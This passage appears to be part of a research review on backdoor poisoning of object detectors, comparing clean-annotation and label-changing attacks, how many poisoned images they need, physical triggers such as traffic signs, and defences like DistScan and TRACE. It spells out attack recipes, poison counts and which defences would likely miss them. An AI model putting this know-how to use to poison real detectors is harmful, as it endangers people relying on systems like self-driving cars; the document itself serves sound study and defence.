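The poison rate is the hardest of these to determine, and a reader who wanted to repeat the retest would have to guess it. Cheng and colleagues used two defaults and never attacked FCOS or DINO, so "default" could mean 10% or 100% for those detectors. For the attack of Luo and colleagues, Dunnett and colleagues give the original rate as 25%, counted over objects, but Luo and colleagues altered 5% of the images in their main experiments.

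The blue square may have weakened the attack. Dunnett and colleagues chose it because their photographs of real signs required it. In their own disappearance attack on traffic signs, all four of the other patterns they tried did better than blue, by 9 to 13 points on FCOS. If scattered patches respond the same way, the retest understates how well they work, but nobody has run that comparison.

The choice of objects to count has the opposite effect. Some COCO objects are blurred or half hidden, and a detector misses them with or without a patch. Cheng and colleagues excluded such objects, while Dunnett and colleagues' definition counts them as successes. Without a clean model's score, we can't tell how much of the 33.4% on FCOS the patch caused. Ordinary misses may still be rare in Dunnett and colleagues' count, since one label-changing attack scored 0.00% on Faster R-CNN in their traffic-sign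 tests. But COCO objects are more varied than signs, so ordinary misses may be more common there.

The retest on COCO also left out the YOLO models, on which the attack had worked best. Dunnett and colleagues used YOLOv5 for traffic signs but excluded the scattered-patch attack there, because image and object sizes vary so much that the number of patches per image would need recalculating. Their test of different poison rates used the same sign dataset, so it doesn't cover this attack either. The retest is therefore good evidence that the original recipe depends on patch size, but weak evidence about how well the attack works on YOLO.

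### Label-changing attacks in the same test

On FCOS and Faster R-CNN, scattering patches of random sizes hid more objects than either label-changing attack. This is surprising because deleting boxes directly trains a detector to miss patched objects. Dunnett and colleagues explain that detectors make so many background predictions that the few for patched objects have little influence on training. On DINO, however, the label-changing attacks succeeded about 97% of the time. DINO's one-to-one matching may help these attacks by concentrating the loss on a single prediction, but Dunnett and colleagues make that argument for misclassification, not disappearance.

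Some label-changing attacks had looked stronger than they were because of how researchers scored them. In the retest on Faster R-CNN, the attack of Luo and colleagues reduced average precision on triggered images, the measure they had used, to 3.75, but the detector still found about 56% of the patched objects.

Misclassification attacks have a similar problem, since detectors often still report the true class. Under Chan and colleagues' attack, detectors reported the target class for more than 99% of patched COCO objects, but they also reported the true class for 45% to 76% of them. On photographs of real signs, Faster R-CNN reported the target class for 94% and the correct class for 99%, so a car that receives both boxes may still stop.

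### A rival attack that controls training

Dunnett and colleagues present an attack of their own in the same paper, which gives them a reason to show that older ones fail. Their attacker controls the training program as well as the data, and adds a term to the loss for each predicted box that overlaps a patched object:

penalty = −log[1 − σ(*z* − τ)]

Here *z* is the box's raw score for the object's true class, τ is a threshold and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The penalty is close to zero when *z* is far below τ and grows roughly linearly with *z* above it. It therefore trains the network to lower the true class's score whenever the patch is present. With scattered patches, the network has to learn that link without such a penalty.

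With half the images poisoned, this attack hid 97% to 98.5% of objects on all three detectors. The comparison with older attacks is uneven because Dunnett and colleagues started from trained detectors and reduced the learning rate, while the older attacks followed the standard training schedules.

They conclude that disappearance attacks are "consistently unreliable" when the attacker can't influence training. That may be true for an attacker who needs to stay hidden every time, but it should reassure developers less. The random-size variant hid more than half of the tested objects on every detector, even though the attacker had no access to the annotations or the training program.

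### New scenes, with the same pasted patch

Cheng and colleagues also backdoored a detector on COCO and tested it on BDD100K, a public set of driving images, without further training. The disappearance attack succeeded 97.5% of the time and the generation attack 91.2%. The backdoor therefore doesn't depend on the kinds of scene in COCO.

They describe this as a simulation of real-world deployment, but here too they pasted the patches in with software, so each patch reached the detector with exactly the colours it had in training. They don't name the detector or give a clean model's score on these images. If they applied their usual size rule, the disappearance test covered mostly vehicles close to the camera.

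### From pasted triggers to real ones

A printed trigger looks different depending on the light, the angle and the camera. *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies this because earlier work had concentrated on classifiers and digital tests. According to Dunnett and colleagues, the paper found that detectors trained on synthetic triggers respond poorly to physical ones. Doan and colleagues' own attack, Morph, pastes extra objects carrying images of real triggers into empty parts of training scenes. The attacker chooses the annotations for these objects, so the attack is label-changing. Their project page, *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset*, shows Morph making real stop, give-way and speed-limit signs invisible to a detector.

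Dunnett and colleagues tested four disappearance attacks, all of which change annotations, on Doan and colleagues' photographs of real signs. They trained on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset (MTSD). Each cell below shows the success rate with triggers pasted onto MTSD test images, then the rate on the photographs, both as percentages averaged over three trigger positions.

| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO | YOLOv5 |
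|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-size boxes (Luo and colleagues) | 62 → 15 | 4 → 1 | 28 → 27 | 65 → 38 |
| Boxes deleted | 59 → 15 | 4 → 1 | 94 → 70 | 65 → 36 |
| Morph | 13 → 15 | 13 → 8 | 64 → 55 | 54 → 51 |
| Dunnett and colleagues' attack | 94 → 60 | 95 → 62 | 98 → 85 | 93 → 66 |

Even the attack that controls training lost 13 to 34 points on real signs. Morph lost at most nine, which fits its design, but it started from a low rate on two detectors. (Dunnett and colleagues had adapted it to hide every kind of sign, so these are not its designers' results.)

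The photographs differ from MTSD in their locations and cameras as well as their triggers, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of a physical trigger alone. The BDD100K result suggests that new scenes alone cause only a small drop, but it comes from a different attack on different objects.

Trigger position also mattered on the signs. When Dunnett and colleagues trained and tested with randomly placed triggers, the success rate of Luo and colleagues' attack with pasted triggers fell from 62% to 33% on FCOS and from 65% to 23% on YOLOv5. Scattered patches have no fixed position relative to an object in training, so their success rate may fall less, but both COCO studies tested them only at the centre.

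### A mug, and a person in front of a car

Liu and colleagues wanted a trigger that works at any size, angle and position. They photographed a real mug from several angles and pasted the photographs into COCO images at random sizes and positions. The attacker changes the annotations and controls training. Across six attack goals, the attack succeeded 91% of the time on average when they moved the mug over the whole image, compared with 21% for an ordinary patch trained at a fixed position. The tests also used pasted photographs, so they show that the detector recognises the mug from many angles, but not whether it would react to a real one on a table in poor light.

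A clean-annotation attacker could use part of this method by scattering photographs of a real object over the background at many sizes. The mug would be a bad choice because COCO has a "cup" class, so a careful annotator would draw a box around it.

The trigger in *Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) is an overlap between two ordinary objects, such as a person standing in front of a car, rather than an added pattern. The attack relies on non-maximum suppression, the step in which a detector keeps the highest-scoring of several overlapping boxes and discards the rest. The attacker trains the detector to score the car above the person, so the detector discards the person's box when the two overlap.

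Three of the four variants add false boxes. The disappearance variant leaves every annotation correct, but the attacker has to change the training loss, which puts it outside the strict clean-annotation setting. This variant hid 82% to 88% of its targets on four YOLO models trained on COCO.

*Phantom* includes outdoor demonstrations with real vehicles and pedestrians, in which a person disappears from the detector's output or is labeled a pizza. Huo and colleagues describe the disappearance as stable across viewpoints and distances, but list high sensitivity to the trigger's size and location as a limitation. The attack fails on DETR, which has no suppression step. Their comparison tables include a clean-label attack but give no success rate for it, so they don't count as a second retest.

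Most evidence from physical triggers involves false annotations, control of training or both. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, by Dao, Doan and Wong, likewise describes existing physical attacks on classifiers as dirty-label, meaning that they rely on false labels. For detectors, the T-shirt videos of Ma and colleagues come closest to an exception, since volunteers wore the trigger in front of a camera, but the resized images had false annotations. *Comprehensive evaluation of cloaking backdoor attacks* (2025) describes a larger collection of about 11,800 images with T-shirts and hats as triggers. Nobody seems to have printed the patch that Cheng and colleagues scattered over empty backgrounds, stuck it on an object and filmed the result.

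## Do these attacks need more poisoned images than attacks that change labels?

For image classifiers, the usual answer is yes. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), a paper about attackers who can falsify labels but can't change the images, clean-label attacks need a higher poison rate and still succeed less often. The paper makes this claim in a survey of earlier work and gives no data for it, but a test by Huynh and colleagues supports it. They found that the original patch attack almost never worked with 2,500 correctly labelled images.

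The number of poisoned images matters because it limits who could carry out the attack. Someone who posts photographs for a web crawler to find could plausibly get twenty of them into a dataset, but altering half of the images requires control of the dataset itself.

### A classifier attack that needed twenty images

Yang and colleagues tested nine existing clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, altering only 20 images, or 0.04% of the training set. Five attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, and three others succeeded 6% to 10% of the time. The best, which uses a generative model to edit what the picture shows, succeeded 35% of the time. The attack of Huynh and colleagues succeeded 6.1% of the time, compared with 97.7% in its designers' tests. Most clean-label attacks therefore do fail when there are few poisoned images.

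The exception was Yang and colleagues' own checkerboard pattern, which succeeded 95.7% of the time with the same 20 images and 74.4% of the time with only one. A better trigger made up for having very few images. But the comparison included no label-changing attack, so it doesn't show that attacks with correct labels need as few poisoned images as attacks that change labels.

The number of poisoned images needed also varied a great deal between datasets. Below, IN-100 is a set of 100 ImageNet classes, and CelebA-8 is a set of face photographs sorted into eight groups.

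| Dataset | Training images | Images altered | Share of dataset | Share of target class | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 96.4 |
| CelebA-8 | 162,770 | 20 | 0.012% | 0.04% | 100.0 |
| IN-100 | 129,395 | 520 | 0.4% | 40% | 83.8 |

A clean-label attacker can use only images that truly belong to the target class, so the size of that class limits the number of poisoned images. An attacker who changes labels can relabel images from any class and has no such limit. On IN-100, a poison rate of 0.4% meant that the attacker had to supply 520 images, or 40% of the target class. With 460 images, the success rate was only 59.2%.

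### The detector results as counts

The table converts the published poison rates for detectors into numbers of images, assuming COCO has 118,000 images. The counts for Chan and colleagues are for COCO, but their success rates also cover PASCAL VOC.

| Goal | Attack and detector | Annotations | Images altered | Poison rate | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | Cheng and colleagues, YOLOv3 | Correct | 1,180 | 1% | 43.9 |
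| | same | Correct | 5,900 | 5% | 92.6 |
| | same | Correct | 118,000 | 100% | 99.5 |
| | same attack, Faster R-CNN | Correct | 118,000 | 100% | 77.0 |
| | same attack, DETR | Correct | 118,000 | 100% | 50.7 |
| | *TransCAB*, YOLOv4 | Correct only at full size | 20 | 0.14% | 59.0 to 94.3 |
| | Chan and colleagues | Boxes deleted | 11,800 to 35,400 | 10% to 30% | 55 to 80 |
| | Luo and colleagues, Faster R-CNN | Boxes set to zero size | about 5,900 | 5% | Not reported |
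| Generation | Cheng and colleagues, four detectors | Correct | about 190 | 0.16% | 91.9 to 99.1 |
| | Chan and colleagues | False boxes added | 11,800 to 35,400 | 10% to 30% | Over 95 |
| Misclassification | *TransCAB*, Faster R-CNN | Correct only at full size | 20 | 0.14% | About 93 |
| | *Mirage*, PointPillars | Correct | 16 scans | 0.5% | 73.0 |

The table doesn't establish that attacks with correct annotations need fewer poisoned images than attacks that change labels. For generation, Cheng and colleagues kept the annotations correct and altered about 190 images, while Chan and colleagues changed them and altered at least 11,800. However, the researchers picked most of these rates for their main experiments, and a rate that worked isn't necessarily the lowest that would have worked.

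The table has no success rate for Luo and colleagues because they measured accuracy on triggered images, which doesn't convert into a share of hidden objects.

An earlier T-shirt attack by Ma and colleagues is missing from the table for a different reason. They say in *TransCAB* that it assumes the attacker trains the victim's model, and such an attacker has no reason to limit the number of poisoned images.

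### Where scattered patches stop working

Cheng and colleagues varied the poison rate for their disappearance attack on YOLOv3, with five patches in each altered image. The success rate was 43.9% at a poison rate of 1%, and 92.6%, 93.5%, 91.9% and 93.1% at rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Increasing the poison rate tenfold, from 5% to 50%, therefore made almost no difference. Altering every image raised the success rate to 99.5%.

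The attack thus weakens sharply somewhere between 5,900 and 1,180 images, and they tested no rate in between. They also didn't repeat the experiment on DETR or Faster R-CNN. For those detectors they altered all 118,000 images, which probably only someone who runs the dataset could do. The results show that the attack can work on both, but not how few altered images it needs. Even 1,180 images is far more than the twenty in *TransCAB*.

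Lowering the poison rate didn't improve accuracy on clean images. The mAP was 42.5 at a 1% rate and 43.9 at 5%, compared with 44.3 for a model trained without poisoned images. Altering fewer images takes an attacker less effort and makes it less likely that a reviewer opens one of them.

It's also unclear whether the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned images or the total number of patches. Five patches per image at a 1% poison rate make 5,900 patches, the same total as one patch per image at 5%. If only the total matters, one patch per image at 5% should succeed about 44% of the time. If the number of images matters, the success rate should stay near 93%. Cheng and colleagues tested single patches only with every image poisoned, so their results can't distinguish the two. The difference matters to an attacker because one small patch is easier to overlook than five.

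### What a poison rate counts

The same percentage means different things in different papers. Dunnett and colleagues describe how the definitions differ among the attacks they retested:

- For Chan and colleagues' attacks, and for their own, the rate is the share of images that contain one poisoned object. It can't exceed the share of images with an object large enough to carry the trigger.
- For Luo and colleagues' attack, it is the share of objects, and an image may contain several poisoned ones.
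- For Cheng and colleagues' attack, it is the share of images, but each image has several patches in its background.
- For Morph, the attack by Doan and colleagues, it is the probability that an empty cell in a grid laid over the image receives a pasted object with a trigger.

Poisoning 5% of objects can alter much more than 5% of images. In a street scene with seven objects, a 5% chance for each object gives a 30% chance that at least one is poisoned. The formula in Luo and colleagues' paper defines the dataset as a list of single objects, each with its own annotation. If they applied the formula literally, their 5% is a share of objects, and they altered considerably more than 5,900 images, so the figure in the table above is a minimum.

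### Share of the dataset or number of images

An attack's success may depend mainly on the number of poisoned images and little on the poison rate, which is their share of the dataset. Clean images don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them lowers the poison rate but doesn't directly train the network to unlearn the trigger. If so, 1,000 poisoned images should work about equally well in a dataset of 20,000 and in one of 100,000, provided that both are trained for the same number of epochs.

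Yang and colleagues' results partly fit this. Twenty poisoned images worked at least as well in the 162,770 face photographs as in the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, though they made up a share less than a third as large. But IN-100 needed 520, even though it is smaller than the face dataset. So the number needed also changes, depending on how diverse the pictures are and how easily the trigger stands out.

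Rare classes complicate the comparison further, because the 190 images in the generation attack were the whole target class. To use the same recipe, an attacker who relies on a web crawler would have to supply or replace every hair dryer photograph the developer collects. If the developer found another thousand ordinary hair dryer photographs, the patch would no longer appear in every image of the class, and Cheng and colleagues' experiments don't show how quickly the success rate would then fall.

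Parsons and Li's experiment also differed in starting from an already trained detector. They trained it for about 40 more passes over the data, so it saw the 16 poisoned scans about 640 times in total. Starting from a trained network made little difference in classifier experiments by Yang and colleagues, although it could make a backdoor harder to plant because the network already recognises the class without the trigger. Yang and colleagues took three networks pretrained on the full ImageNet dataset, which includes all the IN-100 classes, and trained them further on IN-100 with the same 520 poisoned images. The success rates were 79% to 85%, about the same as for a smaller network trained from scratch.

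Architecture also seems to affect how many poisoned images an attack needs. On a vision transformer trained from scratch, the checkerboard attack succeeded 35.8% of the time with 20 altered CIFAR-10 images and 53.6% with 100. Yang and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 is too small to train such networks well. Scattered patches worked worst on DETR, which is also a transformer.

### Raising the poison rate on traffic signs

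Dunnett and colleagues used the traffic-sign dataset MTSD to vary the poison rate for several label-changing attacks and for their own attack, which also controls training. For the two disappearance attacks that remove boxes, higher poison rates hid more signs but lowered accuracy on clean images, a trade-off Luo and colleagues had also found on COCO. On FCOS, raising the rate above 25%, which Dunnett and colleagues took as Luo and colleagues' original setting, still brought gains, but no rate did as well as the attack that controls training. The poison rate barely affected Morph.

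Their own attack improved steadily as they raised the poisoning rate from 1% to 30%, and it worked best between 30% and 75%. It still needed poisoned images even though they controlled the training program.

Dunnett and colleagues take the sweep as evidence that disappearance attacks can't work well through poisoned data alone. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the sweep leaves out scattered patches.

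The sweep also poisoned relatively few images, even at high rates. In a separate test, Dunnett and colleagues describe 50 images as about 2% of the MTSD training data, which implies a training set of about 2,500 images. A 1% poison rate would therefore be about 25 images, and a 100% rate would be at most about 2,500, less than half of the 5,900 that Cheng and colleagues altered on COCO at a 5% rate. Some of the label-changing attacks may have looked weak on signs because the network was trained on too few poisoned examples, even at the highest rates.

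For misclassification, poisoning more images made Chan and colleagues' attack more successful and better at suppressing the sign's true class. But FCOS and Faster R-CNN still reported the true class alongside the false one for many signs, even when every eligible image was poisoned. Dunnett and colleagues judge the attack effective only on DINO and YOLOv5, and only at poisoning rates above 50%.

### Hiding an object

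The evidence doesn't show that disappearance attacks generally need more poisoned images when they leave annotations correct, but they probably do when the attacker can alter only a few images. In the COCO retest, scattered patches of random sizes beat the box-removing attacks on two of three detectors, but each attack used its own "default" poison rate, so the result doesn't show which attack needs fewer poisoned images.

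*TransCAB* gives the best hint of how few poisoned images an attack with missing boxes needs, because the network receives the hidden person without a box. Twenty images hid the person in 59% to 94% of frames, and Ma and colleagues report that success neared 100% as they raised the poisoning rate toward 2%, or about 280 images. Scattered patches reached only 44% with 1,180 images.

One plausible reason for the gap is that removing an object's box trains the network directly to miss the object. When the patch is on an empty wall, the network has to generalize what it learned there to objects.

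But the two experiments differ in almost every other way. A T-shirt covers far more of its object than a small patch does, and *TransCAB* hides only people, in scenes that may resemble those in its poisoned images. Any of these could explain much of the difference.

### Inventing an object

On a standard detection benchmark, attacks with correct annotations have worked with few poisoned images only when the goal was generation. The hair dryer results are good evidence that an attacker who wants a phantom object of a rare class doesn't need false boxes.

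With the same number of poisoned images, an attack that changes labels should do at least as well as one that leaves every box correct. When an attacker pastes a patch on an empty road and draws a "person" box around it, only the patch explains the box, so the network should learn a lot about the patch from each example. It should learn less from a patch on a real hair dryer, because the hair dryer also explains the box. Chan and colleagues' poisoning rates of 10% to 30% probably reflect their choice of settings more than the number of images the attack needs.

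The gap should widen for common classes, because patches on 190 of COCO's many thousands of people would add little to what the network learns from the rest. If 190 false "person" boxes were instead drawn around patches on empty ground, the network would have to use the patch or memorise the pictures. None of the papers discussed here reports either experiment, but the classifier results all suggest the same pattern.

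### Turning one class into another

Classifiers usually need more poisoned images when the labels stay correct. Among attacks on detectors, this is most likely to hold for those that cause misclassification, because there too the network can learn the labels from the pictures without the trigger. There is little published evidence on detectors, however. *Mirage* is the only attack here that leaves annotations correct for the input the network receives, and it works on laser scans.

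Parsons and Li poisoned only 16 of 3,260 scans, but without a test on an unpoisoned detector, it's unclear how much of the attack's success depends on poisoning. They tried poison rates from 0.1% to 15%, or 3 to 489 scans, and success levelled off at 163 to 326 scans. Going from 16 scans to the peak raised success by only ten points, and they chose 16 because the extra success came with a disproportionate loss of accuracy on clean scans.

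They didn't compare their attack with label-changing attacks on laser scans, arguing that those attackers have more power and different goals, so the comparison wouldn't be controlled. That is a fair objection to comparing published success rates, but they could still have run an experiment that put the same trigger on 16 pedestrians relabelled as cars.

Even attacks that change labels may need many poisoned images to reach this goal. CenterNet resists *TransCAB*, and some true classes survive Chan and colleagues' attack. No camera experiment shows how many correctly labelled poisoned images an attack would need to do even that well.

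### The experiment that would decide it

A fair test would use the same detector, training schedule and number of patches for both kinds of attack. To test disappearance attacks, a researcher would pick a random set of COCO images and make two versions of it. In one, each image gets a patch on empty background and keeps all its boxes. In the other, each image gets the same patch on an object, and the researcher deletes that object's box.

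The researcher would then repeat this with, for example, 60, 200, 600, 2,000, 6,000 and 20,000 poisoned images, and record how many poisoned images each version needs to hide half of the test objects. The test should scale the patch to each object, count only objects that the same model finds without the patch, and include a clean model. Each setting needs several training runs, because the choice of images alone changed the result by 35 points in *TransCAB*.

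The other two goals need different pairs:

| Goal | Correct annotations | Changed annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Patch on real people, boxes kept | Patch on empty ground, false "person" box added |
| Misclassification | Patch on real cars, boxes kept | Patch on pedestrians, class changed to "car" |

For generation, the researcher should run the test with both a common class and a rare one, since 190 images were enough only because the class was rare. A misclassification attack should count as successful only if the true class disappears.

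The disappearance test alone takes 108 training runs on COCO, because it covers two versions, six sizes and three detectors, with three runs of each combination. Running it on PASCAL VOC, which has about a tenth as many images, would take much less compute and still give an answer.

None of the papers discussed here includes this experiment. Dunnett and colleagues' retest comes closest because it tests both kinds of attack on the same detectors in the same way, but it uses only one poison rate for each attack, and their sweep of rates leaves out the attack with correct annotations. They plan to release their benchmarking code. If it includes all the attacks in the retest, running the experiment would mainly take computing time.

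## What can a defender check when every annotation is correct?

A developer who gathers pictures from strangers can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the finished detector, or in each picture the detector receives in use. Most published defences were tested on attacks that falsify boxes or take over the training program. For attacks with correct boxes, the only tests are one fine-tuning experiment and the scaling checks that Ma and colleagues tried. How well other defences would work can only be inferred from how they operate.

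### Auditing the boxes

The usual audit compares each picture with its boxes. A person can do this, or a trusted detector can flag boxes that surround nothing and confident detections that have no box. Either method would catch many of Chan and colleagues' edits.

The same audit finds nothing in the images that Cheng and colleagues altered, because a second annotator or a more trusted detector would draw the same boxes that are already in the file. The audit works against *TransCAB* only if the developer runs it on the resized images.

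### Looking for the patch itself

A defender can look for the patches, which are still visible in the images. At a poison rate of 10%, a reviewer who opens twenty images at random has an 88% chance of opening at least one with patches. At a rate of 1%, the chance is 18%. The reviewer also has to look at the background, which annotators have little reason to study.

A program could do this more thoroughly by indexing small windows of every image and counting repeats. Unrelated photographs almost never share an identical block of pixels, so the program should find an opaque patch pasted thousands of times. It would have difficulty detecting half-transparent patches, which mix with a different scene each time, and patches of random size, which Dunnett and colleagues tried. It would also report many harmless repeats, such as date stamps and ordinary watermarks, and an attacker can use a watermark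 as the trigger.

The generation attack should be easier to find by eye. A developer who cropped every boxed hair dryer in Cheng and colleagues' training set and put the crops on one page would see the same square in the middle of each one. Checking all 80 classes this way would take a few hours. The check would be less reliable if an attacker patched only some objects of a common class.

None of the papers discussed here tests either check.

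### Why filters built for classifiers fit badly

Many filters for classifiers sort the training pictures by label, run them through a trained network, and look within each label for a minority whose internal features differ from the rest.

Scattered patches don't belong to any group of examples that share a label, because annotation files don't label background. A filter could treat all unboxed regions as one background class, but it would have to sort through thousands of regions in each of 118,000 images. Comparing whole images is also unlikely to work, since five 30 × 30 patches cover only about 1.5% of a 640 × 480 image. The patched hair dryers do share a label, but every hair dryer has the patch, so there are no clean ones to compare them with.

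Filters that inspect inputs while the model is in use have related problems. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts several of them to detectors for comparison with its own method, TRACE. One, STRIP, measures how uncertain a classifier's predictions become when other content is blended into the input. The adapted version, described in the paper's supplementary material, blends noise into each image 100 times, averages the uncertainty over all detected boxes, and flags images whose average falls outside a set range. One phantom car among twenty real objects would barely change that average, and a vanished pedestrian would contribute nothing to it because it has no box.

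Apart from the scaling checks on *TransCAB*, none of the papers discussed here runs a training-data filter on a detector poisoned with correct annotations.

### Fine-tuning on clean images

Developers often download a trained detector and train it further on their own data, which may weaken a backdoor. Cheng and colleagues tested this with about 21,000 clean images, made up of the PASCAL VOC training sets and COCO's validation set. The generation attack still succeeded nearly 100% of the time, and the disappearance attack more than 90%.

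The generation result is less surprising than it seems from the number of images. VOC has no hair dryer class, and if hair dryers are as rare in COCO's validation set as in its training set, only about eight of the 21,000 images have a labelled hair dryer. More importantly, no clean image contains the patch, so the backdoor can fade only as a side effect of other changes.

Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored traffic-sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, about 2% and 4% of the training data. They ran each setting ten times with different images. They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low under small changes. Their own disappearance attack, in which the attacker controls training, still hid more than 40% of signs in most cases. They did not test Cheng and colleagues' attack, so their results cover only attacks that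 change annotations.

The two experiments differ in their detectors, data and amount of fine-tuning, so they can't show whether correct annotations make a backdoor more persistent. Both suggest that fine-tuning on clean images is a poor defence.

A developer who knew the trigger could do much better by pasting it onto boxed objects and onto empty ground, keeping the boxes correct, and training on the result. The network would then have to learn to ignore the trigger, so finding the trigger is the valuable step.

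### What the other defences were tested on

Zhang (2024), in *Towards Robust Object Detection*, compares the outputs of a detector's two stages. DistScan, the method in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), counts the classes in a detector's raw predictions. TRACE and *ODPure* work on each image the detector receives.

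| Defence | What it examines | What the defender needs | Attacks in its designers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module inconsistency analysis | A finished two-stage detector | Scores from both stages | Luo and colleagues' zero-size boxes |
| DistScan | A finished detector | Raw predictions, a few clean images, class counts | Chan and colleagues' four attacks, and Detector Collapse |
| TRACE | Each input | The detector's output only | Chan and colleagues' four attacks, Luo and colleagues' attack, Detector Collapse, and one that changes only annotations |
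| *ODPure* | Each input | The detector's output only, and an image-restoration model | Chan and colleagues' misclassification, disappearance and generation attacks |

In Detector Collapse, the attacker controls training so that one trigger either fills the whole scene with false boxes or hides every object in it. None of the four defences was tested on an attack that leaves annotations correct. Whether they would work against one depends on whether they detect the trigger's effect or traces of false labels.

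### Rebuilding the trigger

Django (2023) and ODSCAN (2024) search a trained detector for a trigger. They start from clean pictures and optimise a small pattern until pasting it on objects of one class makes the detector report another. If a small pattern succeeds almost every time, the detector is probably backdoored. Testing every pair of classes takes a lot of computation, since COCO's 80 classes make 6,320 ordered pairs. ODSCAN narrows the search by assuming that the trigger acts locally and turns one victim class into one target class. Django gives more weight to the boxes that are easiest to attack. Both need access to the model's weights and, according to Zhang and colleagues, training data.

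Later papers that describe these tools mention no test on attacks with correct annotations. The approach shouldn't depend on how the backdoor got into the detector, because it needs only a detector that reacts to a local pattern. The hair dryer attack suits this approach fairly well, since it has a small patch and a single target class. Scattered patches fit ODSCAN's assumptions less well, because they hide objects of every class rather than one victim class.

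The form of the patch may be a bigger obstacle. Wang and colleagues report that ODSCAN searches for a patch of one solid colour and can't recover a structured pattern such as a chessboard. In their tests, ODSCAN classified every model as clean, even after they raised its optimisation steps from 30 to 100. These tests used scene-wide attacks, which ODSCAN wasn't designed to detect. When they added Chan and colleagues' more local attacks, it reached an average AUROC of 0.58. AUROC is the probability that a method scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the limitation they describe would also apply to Cheng and colleagues' noise patch.

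### When the two stages disagree

Zhang assumes that a backdoor is usually in only one stage of a two-stage detector, so a trigger should make the stages' scores for the same region diverge. The method computes the absolute difference between the two scores for each region, discards small differences, and averages the rest. A detector is suspect if the average exceeds 0.58.

On four two-stage detectors, the average was 0.46 to 0.55 for clean versions and 0.61 to 0.72 for backdoored ones. The threshold falls between the two groups, but four pairs of averages don't show how well it would work on a new detector. The published algorithm runs on pictures that contain the trigger, and a defender normally doesn't have such pictures.

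To remove the backdoor, Zhang resets the suspect stage to random values and fine-tunes the whole detector on clean data. This raised Faster R-CNN's average precision on triggered images from 8.8 to 28.5, compared with 14.9 for fine-tuning alone. Accuracy on clean images fell by 5.2 to 7.6 points across the four detectors, though the loss is given as below 4% in the abstract. In the results table, the scores after the repair are identical on clean and triggered images for all six accuracy measures on all four detectors. Patches covering 1% of each object should change at least some of these numbers, so one set may be a copying error.

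It is hard to predict how well the method would work against scattered patches. Cheng and colleagues' heat maps show the first stage's score dropping where an object carries the patch. If the second stage still recognises the object, the scores will diverge and the method should raise an alarm. If both stages treat the region as background, the scores will agree and the method will miss the backdoor. The method may therefore detect the backdoor most easily when the backdoor is least effective at hiding objects. It also can't be used on YOLO, where scattered patches hid the most objects.

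The direction of the disagreement can also change. In Wang and colleagues' tests on the attack that floods a scene with false boxes, the method had an AUROC of 0.00 because it scored every backdoored Faster R-CNN as more consistent than every clean one.

### Counting classes in the raw output

DistScan uses the predictions a detector makes before non-maximum suppression discards the overlapping boxes. Wang and colleagues argue that the mix of classes in these predictions roughly matches the mix in the training annotations, and that a backdoor distorts the predicted mix even on clean images. They run a small set of clean images through the detector, count the predictions of each class above a confidence of 0.0005, and compare the proportions with those of the annotated boxes. They measure the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the proportions match, and treat a model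 with a large divergence as suspect.

DistScan's accuracy averaged 97% on 288 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN models. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on those same models, which inflates the result, though they did the same for the rival methods. Of the backdoored models, they kept only those that failed almost completely on triggered images. DistScan's average AUROC was 0.87 in a wider test that included YOLOv8, DETR and the local attacks of Chan and colleagues.

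Clean-annotation attacks are probably where this defence is weakest. Wang and colleagues found that targeted attacks raise the predicted share of their target class and that disappearance attacks lower it. False boxes could produce that shift directly. Chan and colleagues' generation attack, for example, adds at least 11,800 "person" boxes to COCO, so a detector would learn to predict people more often even if it ignored the trigger. (Detector Collapse also interferes with the training program, which could distort the predictions in other ways.)

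Scattered patches add and remove no boxes, so this source of the shift is absent. The hair dryer attack also leaves the number of hair dryers unchanged, and the class is so rare that a moderate change in its predictions would hardly affect the total. DistScan could still succeed if learning the patch disturbs ordinary predictions in some other way, but clean mAP fell only slightly in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, which gives little reason to expect this.

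### Changing the background behind an object

TRACE looks for triggers that are unusually insensitive to context. Detectors rely partly on the scene, so their confidence in a real car falls when the car appears in an unlikely place. Zhang and colleagues found that when a trigger was planted to be detected as a person, the detector's confidence stayed nearly the same wherever they put the trigger.

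To test a picture, TRACE blends different backgrounds into 50 copies of it, at 15% opacity in the paper's main illustration, and measures how much the confidence of each detected object varies across the copies. An object whose confidence hardly changes is suspicious. Stop signs and other objects with a standard appearance also have very stable confidence, so TRACE compares each suspicious object with a reference picture of its class and ignores close matches.

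When a trigger makes an object vanish from the detector's output, there is no confidence score to track, so TRACE adds small foreground patches at many positions and measures how the detections change. Detections stay fairly stable in a clean image but vary more when a trigger is hiding objects, because the trigger suppresses detections in the area around it.

Zhang and colleagues report that their defence, TRACE, achieved a 30% improvement in AUROC over earlier defences across seven attacks. They included only attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time. TRACE did noticeably worse when the trigger was two ordinary objects appearing together.

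TRACE detects triggers by their behavior, which should be much the same however the attacker planted them. It requires the detector's response to a trigger to survive a change of background, and the response to Cheng and colleagues' generation attack does, since the attack also worked on unfamiliar driving scenes. No one has tested whether the detector's confidence is also steady enough. Scattered patches on DETR hid objects only half the time, and TRACE has no published results on a backdoor that weak.

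### Damaging the picture and restoring it

*ODPure* tries to destroy the trigger so that the detector can go on working. For each input, it does the following:

1. Make 45 damaged copies, using 15 kinds of corruption such as blur, noise and artificial snow, each at three strengths.
2. Restore each copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that fills in plausible detail.
3. Run the detector on all 45 restored copies.
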